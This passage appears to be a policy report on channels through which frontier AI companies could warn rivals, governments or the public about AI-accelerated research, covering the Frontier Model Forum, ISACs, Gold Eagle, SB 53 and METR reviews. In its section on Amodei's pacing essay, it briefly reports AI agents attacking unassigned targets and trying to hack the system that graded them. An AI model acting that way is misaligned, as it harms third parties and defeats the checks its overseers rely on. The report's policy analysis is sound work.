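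How a recipient uses a warning matters less for jailbreaks, because a recipient that blocks one usually does the sender no harm. With research speedup, the permitted and forbidden uses both depend on knowing that a certain way of automating research works.

### The first year

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, published in February 2026, reports that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this supported members' efforts to make their models safer. The forum also used the agreement to develop guidance on dual-use prompts, which are requests in biology or cybersecurity that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, along with datasets for testing how models respond.

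These results suggest that competitors in AI can exchange sensitive technical material, which was not obvious beforehand. But the forum is describing its own program, and it doesn't say how many reports members sent, whether all six contributed, or how quickly anyone acted on a report. Its public account could look the same if one member had contributed nearly everything.

The specific examples are also all about misuse or security. Model autonomy is covered, and the forum says in general terms that members shared covered information, but it doesn't describe a report on autonomy. So the first year is decent evidence that a channel can work for jailbreaks, but weak evidence that a company would tell its rivals how fast its research was going. There is also no evidence that a member tried to share this and failed.

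The forum plans to extend the agreement to other frontier developers on a trial basis and to build further channels with governments. It also wants to share tools that are too sensitive to publish. In May 2026 it described the results as "promising" and said expansion was still under way.

### Why early signals might belong in a voluntary channel

The forum's May 2026 brief gives the best general argument for keeping such warnings voluntary. It starts from the complaint that people use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably.

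Information sharing, as the Frontier Model Forum uses the term, is a continuous exchange of findings among companies, researchers and governments. They share before anything has gone wrong, because they expect to learn something in return. Incident reporting means formally notifying a government authority that a defined event has taken place, usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, and is mostly done by the company's own technical, legal and security staff.

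The forum argues that voluntary channels are usually better than mandatory reporting for events that are worth knowing about but are not incidents, such as near misses, anomalies and false positives. It reasons that a legal duty to report every worrying sign would give the authority more reports than it could handle, and that companies would share less with each other if they thought sharing might trigger the duty. The forum therefore advises against information-sharing schemes in which taking part creates reporting obligations.

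A speedup fits this description fairly well. Nothing has broken, nobody has been hurt, and the measurement may be wrong. If a company had to notify a regulator whenever an internal survey suggested that research was going faster, its managers might stop running the surveys. An engineer who could call a counterpart at another company and ask whether they were seeing the same thing would probably learn more, and sooner.

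The argument for a voluntary channel works better for early warnings of acceleration, such as a notice that a company is nearing a speedup of 3. A notice that it has reached 3 looks more like a defined event, and the forum recommends that mandatory reports depend on "concrete thresholds or harm categories". By the forum's reasoning, a voluntary channel could handle warnings that a company is approaching a threshold, and a reporting law could take over once the company crosses it. The forum's brief does not discuss research speedup, although it mentions broader concerns about autonomous action and loss of control.

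The forum's members would also be the companies bound by a reporting law, so they have an interest in limiting mandatory reporting. The argument may still be right, and the utility lawyers' worries about E-ISAC lend it some support. But the forum would probably want more of the reporting to be voluntary than a regulator would.

The brief also warns that important information may not reach the people who need it when nobody is responsible for receiving or acting on that category of information. This applies to the forum's own agreement, because nobody currently has that responsibility for research speedup. An FMF member that wanted to send a warning tomorrow would have to decide which category to use, and the recipients would have to decide which team should read it.

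### Extending the agreement or building something new

Advocates of more confidential sharing among AI developers disagree about whether it requires a new organization. *AI Security Priorities* drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. Among the ten top priorities, they ranked building "dedicated, trusted systems" for sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Only a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI ranked higher in importance.

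Some of the researchers behind the ranking work for companies that sell AI security services, and they disclose that several of the paper's recommendations could expand their market. They don't name information sharing among those recommendations, so there is less reason to distrust this result. However, the participants were ranking security measures and had in mind systems that would include government and other industries, so the ranking supports some kind of AI security center, not a private channel about research pace.

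Meserole, by contrast, told Congress that policymakers should strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, because building on trusted relationships is faster. He counted the FMF agreement and the developers' own arrangements with the US government among those channels, and said that they complement the established ISACs. He also asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets companies share, and wanted channels to focus on a few meaningful signals rather than volume.

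He runs one of the channels he was recommending, so his preference for it is unsurprising, but he may still be right on this subject. There are few frontier developers, and most of the largest already belong to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Its members took about a year to settle the scope and legal protections of their agreement, and a new body would have to repeat much of that work.

The easiest option would be for the six members to amend their existing agreement. They could add research speedup as an example of a capability of concern, and add a permitted use that lets a recipient change the pace of its own development. The forum says it intends to refine the agreement over time, but it is unclear whether it would go this far. Its stated reason for keeping the scope narrow is to make shared information actionable, and members might doubt that a speedup figure is actionable.

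Either option could include a neutral agent like the one *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* proposed. The agent might tell members only that at least one of them had crossed a threshold. This would protect the sender's methods better than the FMF's current list of uses does, though probably not the sender's identity.

### Amodei's call for pacing

Amodei's essay is the most prominent call by a developer for companies to coordinate on the speed of AI progress. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm they have done so. He does not want to stop training models.

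Besides recursive self-improvement, Amodei cites a July 2026 incident as a reason for changing his mind. A group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. The agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He asks every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. An ISAC asks roughly the same of its members when it circulates a report of a break-in at one of them.

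He also explains why he rejected slowing down in 2023. Models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn a lot from them with more time. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

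His plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, a step Anthropic has committed to take on its own. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including on the hard problem of verifying compliance.

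The agreement among companies that Amodei discusses would need information much like an acceleration warning, because companies could hardly keep to a shared limit on the rate of progress without knowing something about each other's rates. But he doesn't argue for keeping that information from governments or the public. He says that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he also says he thinks regulation would be the most effective way to pace progress, because it would cover companies that refuse to cooperate. His essay therefore supports the claim that developers can't handle a speedup alone more than it supports private warnings as the solution.

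Several competitors quickly backed Dario Amodei. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also accept outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither statement fully endorsed the plan and that Musk named no specific policy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support, and that President Trump rejected a slowdown. In these accounts, none of the three executives promised to tell rivals how fast their own research was going, which would have been a bigger commitment than a supportive post.

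The American Conservative objects that pacing would create a cartel, because heavy rules would burden new companies more than rich ones like Anthropic, and coordination would let the incumbents protect their position. This objection applies less directly to a warning channel, which by itself would impose no rules on startups. But startups outside the channel would know less about the state of the technology than their largest competitors. FS-ISAC avoids much of this problem by admitting thousands of firms, whereas the FMF has six members.

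By November 2026, Amodei had put more weight on law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined federal legislation with five elements, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Amodei also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If Congress passed a speed limit, companies would presumably have to report their pace to an authority. A private channel would then matter mainly for signals that appeared before a company reached the legal threshold.

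### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three FMF members, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have meanwhile been planning a separate organization to set standards for the industry. They were discussing it before Amodei published his first essay, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

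On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), who had not independently verified the report, adds in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies modeled it on FINRA, the organization through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The comparison is imperfect because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA.

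The companies originally wanted federal oversight as well. A draft executive order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's report. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved.

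The planned body would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself, or how it would divide testing with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The group expected Meta and many developers of open models to fall outside the first assessments, though the standards could apply to them if their models became capable enough.

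None of these functions is a confidential exchange of early signals. In the FMF's terms, the authority would handle incident reporting and leave information sharing where it is. It could still help with acceleration warnings by defining how to measure a speedup, since a warning means little if each company calculates the figure differently. Putting the warning channel inside the authority would be riskier, because a body that certifies auditors and sets standards may end up judging its members. E-ISAC has the same difficulty inside NERC.

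李 reports that one person who had worked with the FMF doubted a new organization would solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to worries about risk. The FMF's record gives this doubt some support. Its mandate already included sharing information with governments, but more than two years after its founding, its agreement still covered only its members.

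There is no public sign that the authority had launched by early December 2026, but its tentative schedule ran into 2027, so the companies haven't necessarily dropped it. Some of its intended work has started under a White House accord on AI safety signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose representatives met administration officials on December 3 to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026, and committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. These commitments partly overlap with the authority's plan to certify auditors, and they include Meta, which the authority did not expect to assess at first.

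Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, have also agreed to provide early warnings and to shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. They made the commitment in November 2026, when they joined six governments in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit does not say what would count as a warning or who would receive it, and notes that enforcement is unclear. Google and Meta had not signed.

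## The case for a channel that includes the government

A developer that warns only its rivals can't make them respond. Officials can restrict exports, negotiate with other countries and ask Congress for a law that covers every company. People who want the government in the channel therefore think a warning of research speedup is of little use until it reaches someone with public authority. They also argue that officials hold intelligence the companies lack, so a company that reports would learn something in return.

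### What officials could add

Members of Congress have already made the argument about authority, though so far mostly about hacking. At a hearing in June 2026, Representative Andy Ogles, who chairs a House subcommittee on cybersecurity, said that the federal government "cannot be the last to understand" what the newest models can do, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Finding out late could do even more harm during a research speedup. If a developer is working at three times its old pace, officials who find out six months late have missed progress that would once have taken eighteen months.

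Officials can also pass on a warning more credibly than a company can. On June 22, 2026, the intelligence services of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, known as the Five Eyes, publicly warned that AI models capable of serious hacking were only months from broad availability. In *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*, a Cipher Brief columnist who has worked in intelligence could not recall another joint public warning from them. But a developer that confided in these agencies would have little control over whether they published their own warning based on what it told them.

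Companies and government agencies should share intelligence in both directions. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, describes this as a well-established best practice, but acknowledges that some intelligence is too sensitive to share because it could reveal sources or methods. It focuses mainly on the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model's abilities. A model that speeds up AI research would be an especially attractive target, so a developer that reported one would have good reason to ask which foreign intelligence services were trying to steal it.

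A developer would also want to know how far behind its foreign competitors were. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said in June that China was "months, if not now weeks" from matching US frontier AI, according to The Cipher Brief. Developers have no good way to check such a claim, but intelligence agencies might. If the agencies believed the gap was a year, a developer would have more room to slow down, but if they agreed with Garbarino, the developer would probably speed up. Sharing intelligence could therefore make a pause less likely. It is also unclear how much the agencies know about the pace of research inside Chinese labs.

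### Hersman's fusion center

Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI and a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, has probably made the most detailed public case for a standing channel. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where government and company staff would combine what each side knows about people trying to misuse AI.

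Private companies lead AI development, she points out, so the government learns about dangerous capabilities only from them. The companies are designing safeguards against attackers they know little about, because much of the relevant intelligence is classified. No existing agency or industry group has the combination of legal authority, secure computers and cleared staff needed to bring together what the companies know about capabilities and what the government knows about attackers. Without a permanent body, she argues, both sides will keep improvising in each crisis.

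Her center would start with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are common, and companies already have ways to share reports about them, but nothing comparable exists for biological threats. She cites a benchmark on which AI models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, though she acknowledges that it measures knowledge, not the ability to build a weapon. The center's staff would run classified tests on models, judge whether publishing certain data would be dangerous, and send warnings in a crisis.

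Hersman also wants to protect the companies. Officials could not use shared threat data for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and companies acting in good faith would get a safe harbor from liability. The center would not collect foreign intelligence or do police work. Its model would be the National Counterterrorism Center, which US officials set up to combine different agencies' intelligence on terrorism. Companies would help govern the new center, so that the government could not take information without giving any back.

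A report of research speedup would not fit this center well. Hersman's list of what companies should provide includes "model capability findings", which might cover it. But she excludes proprietary information, and a company's research pace is almost certainly proprietary. The center is also meant to track malicious actors, and a speedup doesn't involve one. She does want the plan to let the center expand quickly to new topics, so officials could add research speedup later.

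Security clearances would limit what the government could tell developers in return. Hersman expects that only a small number of company staff, all of them US citizens, would get clearances. Others might receive one-time briefings or "tear line" reports, from which officials have removed the most secret parts. A developer could send a warning without clearances but would need them to hear what the agencies know about Chinese labs, and possibly only one or two of its executives would be cleared to hear it.

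### Who in government would receive it

Hersman's proposal builds on earlier ideas for telling the government about dangerous capabilities. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* adapted a practice from software security, where a researcher who discovers a flaw tells the vendor before telling the public. Under the plan, anyone who found evidence of a dangerous capability, such as a developer or an outside tester, would send it to a central coordinator. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to prepare a response.

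This makes sense for a model that helps people design pathogens, because health agencies could begin preparing. It is less clear who could defend against a research speedup. Other developers could slow down or improve their safeguards, and officials could set limits, but nobody could develop the equivalent of a vaccine. A coordinator would need to decide beforehand who should receive reports of a speedup.

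*After Mythos*, a national security playbook from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is more specific. It recommends that the White House make the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) the central point for information on AI risk, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This is fairly close to Hersman's idea, since the National Counterterrorism Center is part of ODNI. The playbook's stated reason is that defenders need information quickly to fix software flaws before attackers find them, which again has little to do with the pace of research.

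The choice of recipient matters because the government has created several channels since 2025, under different agencies, and none has clear responsibility for research speedup.

### The AI-ISAC and the objection to it

The AI-ISAC is the closest of these to this report's subject, at least in name. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber director to create it. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry.

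In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said that a draft memo was circulating among agencies and that he knew of no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that the memo contained a couple of options and that officials were still working out how to balance government and industry leadership. There seems to have been no official update since.

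Andersen wanted to get the design right so that the industry would not feel the need to build "a separate, parallel group" later. The industry had arguably already built one, because the Frontier Model Forum's members had been sharing information under their own agreement for almost a year.

Under the Action Plan, the AI-ISAC would share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure industries. Cybersecurity Dive gives sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models as examples. A research speedup is not a security threat of this kind, so it would fall outside the AI-ISAC's scope. Critical infrastructure companies are also the wrong audience, because a water utility, for example, can't do anything about a developer's research pace, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

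The center's eventual charter could create a smaller group for this purpose, closer to the membership that *AI Integrity* suggested. But that membership includes the FBI, and a developer's lawyers would probably object to discussing internal research in front of federal investigators.

IT-ISAC, the technology industry's center, opposes creating an AI-ISAC. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is only one of many tools attackers use. Phishing and customized malware don't have their own ISACs, and ISACs are valuable partly because their analysts look at every kind of threat together and tell members which matter most. IT-ISAC says it already has forums for AI threats and exchanges information with other centers through a national council. If the government has intelligence about AI-driven attacks, nothing prevents it from sharing that intelligence now.

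IT-ISAC has an interest in avoiding a competitor, but for cyberattacks its argument is good. In January 2025, CISA also published a guidebook on voluntarily sharing information about AI cyber threats, as Smith (2025) reported in *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community*, so companies had at least two places to send a report before the Action Plan existed. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber coordinator, was less certain. He told CyberScoop that AI phishing may turn out to be "still phishing", or may be different enough to need a new approach.

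The argument doesn't apply to research speedup, because attackers don't use speedup and IT-ISAC doesn't claim to have a forum for it. Its analysts would be no better able than FS-ISAC's to judge whether a developer's figure was right. IT-ISAC could still save time by hosting a small closed group of developers and supplying the legal agreements and secure platform, but the Frontier Model Forum could do that too.

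### Gold Eagle

The government created its Gold Eagle clearinghouse much faster. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and gave officials 30 days to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with voluntary help from industry. The White House announced in July that the clearinghouse was already receiving reports.

The Treasury Department runs Gold Eagle, with contributions from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Department, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Critical infrastructure operators, open-source software providers and other companies also take part. White House cyber director Sean Cairncross said participants included developers of open-source AI models but did not name any, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

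Participants share software vulnerabilities through a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed. Advanced models can find flaws in code faster than companies can fix them, so several organizations may report the same flaw while a more serious one waits. Gold Eagle's staff check the reports, remove duplicates and decide which fixes are most urgent. Officials plan to use models such as Anthropic's Mythos to look for more flaws.

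Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* notes that Gold Eagle doesn't replace existing disclosure programs, and that companies should still report active attacks through other channels. It also advises companies to check whether the 2015 sharing act covers what they submit. A report of research speedup would be outside Gold Eagle's scope, because it doesn't identify a flaw that anyone could patch.

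Gold Eagle shows that the government can start a channel within weeks when officials have a deadline, one agency in charge and a narrow task. The AI-ISAC had three agencies and no published deadline. A channel for acceleration warnings could have a narrow task like Gold Eagle's, but officials would start without an existing reporting system like the one software researchers already used.

The same order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a voluntary system for testing powerful models before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in its section on this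 testing authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

A model could speed up AI research enormously without being good enough at hacking to qualify. The access period is also tied to a planned release, so a developer could use a model internally for months to speed up its own research before showing it to any partner, or never release it at all. The order lets developers ask about models still under development, but only whether they meet the hacking threshold.

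### ANCHOR-CI

In early July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security launched the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. It replaces CIPAC, a framework under which officials and infrastructure companies had held private discussions since 2006. The Trump administration ended CIPAC in March 2025, and some industries then stopped discussing certain sensitive issues with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive.

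CISA manages ANCHOR-CI, a set of advisory councils in which companies, officials and intelligence staff review threats and make recommendations to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Some councils cover one infrastructure sector, and others cover links between sectors, industries that span several sectors, or regions. The system has an initial two-year term, which the department can renew.

AI is not one of the 16 sectors that the government counts as critical infrastructure. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* describes an August 2026 report by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, which argues that AI should be one and that CISA should lead the sector. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop that agencies would probably fight over that role, as they had over space. But he also said that CISA's director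 can now add individual companies to existing sectors, so a developer could join a council without waiting for the designation.

A developer on a council could raise research speedup as part of a general discussion of threats. But a council's job is to give advice, and the department wants each one to include companies of different sizes and from different places, which is too many people for a warning meant to stay among a few. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, also complained that ANCHOR-CI lacks the legal protections that let companies speak candidly under CIPAC. If hospitals are reluctant to describe break-ins without those protections, developers would probably be at least as reluctant to describe their research.

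### Testing agreements and the White House accord

CAISI is probably the federal body best able to understand a warning that AI research is speeding up, because its staff test AI models. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements with its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, giving it access to major new models before and after release. Hersman lists CAISI among the existing bodies that can alert authorities to AI risks, in its case through voluntary sharing and unclassified tests.

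Speedup is closer to this remit than to Gold Eagle's. Testers could find that a model had become much better at running machine learning experiments, which would be important evidence. But they couldn't tell from the model's abilities alone how much AI was speeding up its developer's research. The developer would have to volunteer the rest of the information, and the agreements, which focus on testing models, don't clearly call for that.

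The White House accord of September 2026 allows a closer look inside the companies, because an outside auditor with good access might notice that a company's research had accelerated. But none of the commitments CNA reported requires anyone to tell officials about research speed. A warning could reach the government through the audits if the minimum standards due in January 2027 required auditors to look for a speedup and report it.

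On October 4, Trump announced another possible recipient, a task force he called the "Super Intelligence Force". It would coordinate the government's engagement with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). "Engagement" with AI firms is broader than any of the other remits and could include receiving reports of research speedup. The task force's reported work so far is more conventional. In November it discussed standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026), which credits Reuters.

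CISA had no visible role in the task force by early November. Experts told Geller that its absence could hurt cooperation with infrastructure operators (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). This might matter less for speedup warnings, which would come from a few AI companies rather than thousands of utilities. CISA may also have lacked the staff to handle them. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), Daniel said it lacked the "bench strength" to advise policymakers on AI and hacking. But CISA has the most practice of any agency at handling companies' confidential reports, and a new task force would have to earn companies' trust from scratch.

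### The suspension of Mythos and Fable

In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. The episode supports the case for a standing channel, but it also gives companies a reason not to join one.

That spring, Anthropic had decided that Mythos was too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities, and had given selected cyber defenders controlled access through Project Glasswing. On June 12, officials made the company take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision and said the trigger was a narrow jailbreak that didn't work universally. The two sides reached an agreement, and access returned on June 30. Officials appear to have used export controls, since The Cipher Brief reports that Washington restricted the export of a leading frontier model on national security grounds.

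Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" in which officials and the company made up the rules as they went because they had no shared facts or standard process. With a permanent channel, engineers on both sides could have agreed in advance on how to test a reported jailbreak and what would count as serious. They might still have disagreed, but perhaps for only a few days and without an 18-day shutdown. By this argument, a warning of research speedup would go even worse without a channel, because officials have less experience with speedups than with jailbreaks.

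A company's lawyers could draw the opposite conclusion. Officials learned of a weakness in a product and took it off the market over its developer's objections. Hersman herself describes the government's use of its powers as "seemingly punitive and arbitrary" and says trust is running low. A developer deciding whether to report a threefold speedup would have to consider that officials might restrict the model responsible while rivals that had reported nothing carried on.

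The timing makes this worse, because the suspension came ten days after Trump signed the order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Officials didn't necessarily break that promise, since it covered only the order's own testing system and export controls are a separate power. But the suspension shows that a company can't rely on one program's assurances to restrain the rest of the government. This is a particular problem for CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department, because the department also administers export controls on commercial technology. NERC, which runs E-ISAC, has the same problem.

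The weight the lawyers' view deserves depends on how officials found out about the jailbreak, which Hersman doesn't say. If Anthropic told them, its candor cost it 18 days of sales. If they heard from someone else, staying quiet would not have protected the company, and a channel might have let it explain the problem before they acted.

Hersman's proposed ban on punitive use might not have prevented the suspension either, because officials would have said they were protecting the public, not punishing Anthropic. A stricter rule could forbid the government from restricting a company because of anything it had reported. That would reassure developers, but it would also remove much of the government's authority to act, which was the reason for telling it.

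E-ISAC lets only general trends influence later standards, which suggests a compromise for acceleration warnings. Officials who received a warning could agree not to act against the sender alone, and use it to test every developer or to ask Congress for limits on all of them. The other developers might still guess whose report had prompted the new rules, but the sender would not be the only one subject to them.

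## The case for warning outsiders instead of rivals

A confidential channel, even one that includes officials, leaves out almost everyone a research speedup would affect. The members of a banking center are themselves the targets of the attacks they report, and the public usually loses little by hearing a few days later. Frontier developers, by contrast, are causing the speedup, and the rivals they would warn privately would like to speed up too. The risks of faster AI progress fall mostly on people outside the channel.

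### The objection to a private club

Secrecy would also give members an advantage over startups, and over customers, workers and investors, who would learn of a speedup only after the largest developers had adjusted their plans. In November 2026 METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was progressing. At the time Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest stock offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If Anthropic had warned only its rivals, they would have known something important about the company that people buying its shares did not.

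Some critics distrust the companies' motives for wanting to talk to each other. Amodei said that some kinds of coordination between labs would require an antitrust exemption (Kahn, 2026, *Push for AI regulation mounts*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". They also offer a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington", so they don't seem to oppose all contact between the companies. A warning channel that needed no exemption would avoid their main complaint, if US law allowed such a channel.

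Public warnings have recently had more visible effects than private ones. In September 2026, Anthropic scientist Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build AI they "may not be able to control", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Kahn reports that warnings from Coxon and other employees dominated the news for a week and that chief executives and politicians felt they had to respond, after years in which efforts to regulate AI had mostly stalled. By then, the Frontier Model Forum's members had been able to share confidential warnings for 18 months, with no public sign that this had slowed anyone down.

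However, Kahn thinks Coxon's warning spread partly because people had just read about the Hugging Face attack, since better-known people had given similar warnings before with less effect. Coxon was also warning about the race in general, so his case is weak evidence of how the public would react to a specific figure for research speedup.

### Publishing the measurements

The simplest alternative is for companies to publish what they know about their own pace, as the Institute for Progress recommends. Anthropic already covers the risks of automated research in its periodic Risk Reports and estimates its speedup in system cards, the documents that come with new models. It has also set a threshold, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development closely, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic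 on the cusp of RSI?* explains. In November Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, promised a further report on the speed of AI progress inside the company.

OpenAI has chosen a different measure, perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In November it published data on how its models' perplexity had improved over time, according to Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*. It asked other developers to publish the same data and suggested using it to pace AI development. The trend would show how fast one stage of training is improving, but not how much of the improvement is due to AI. Companies' trends would also be hard to compare unless they all tested their models on the same text.

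Publication lets outsiders look for mistakes. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since. Anthropic was expected to revise the public version. METR had also seen non-public material, so its review did not rely on publication alone, but a company that sent the same survey only to its rivals would have been under less pressure to correct it.

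The main reply is that publication discourages detail. Anthropic's August 2026 report, for example, had a public and a private version. In the public version, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added that it seemed "plausible" that the overall speedup exceeded that factor. METR read both versions and said publicly that the published one understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

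A company may have honest reasons for telling the public less, besides the fear of alarming investors. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment, writing that publishing the exact causes of the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That would increase the risks METR was worried about.

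But this is a poor argument for a channel among developers. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and those developers would be the channel's members. A company that blacks out passages in a public report to keep them from competitors will not send those competitors the same passages in confidence unless it trusts them to follow the rules on use, which would be very hard to enforce. Anthropic's reasoning supports telling evaluators or officials, and telling the public the overall result, but not telling rivals the details.

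The worry about investors also looks weaker than it did. Anthropic let METR publish that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, in the same month that it planned to sell shares. Altman told Fortune that he would have no problem telling investors that OpenAI had put safety ahead of profit, and that they had been warned this could happen. His interview remark is weaker evidence than the METR report, which suggests that at least one company can publish a rough figure even when investors are paying close attention.

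### Duties to report to authorities

Governments can also require companies to report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, these developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks.

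California already has a confidential channel for risks inside AI companies. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and it exempts those summaries from public records requests. It also lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymized annual report on the safety incidents it has reviewed, so the public would hear little about any one company.

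SB 53 does not clearly cover a speedup. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident has to involve a model doing something specific, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, and a threefold speedup is not such an incident. A developer that thought a speedup made loss of control more likely would probably have to say so in its summary, but one that had not assessed the question could leave it out. The separate duty to report safety incidents within 15 days covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone, not a change in the pace of research. The summaries also go to an office that mostly prepares for wildfires and earthquakes.

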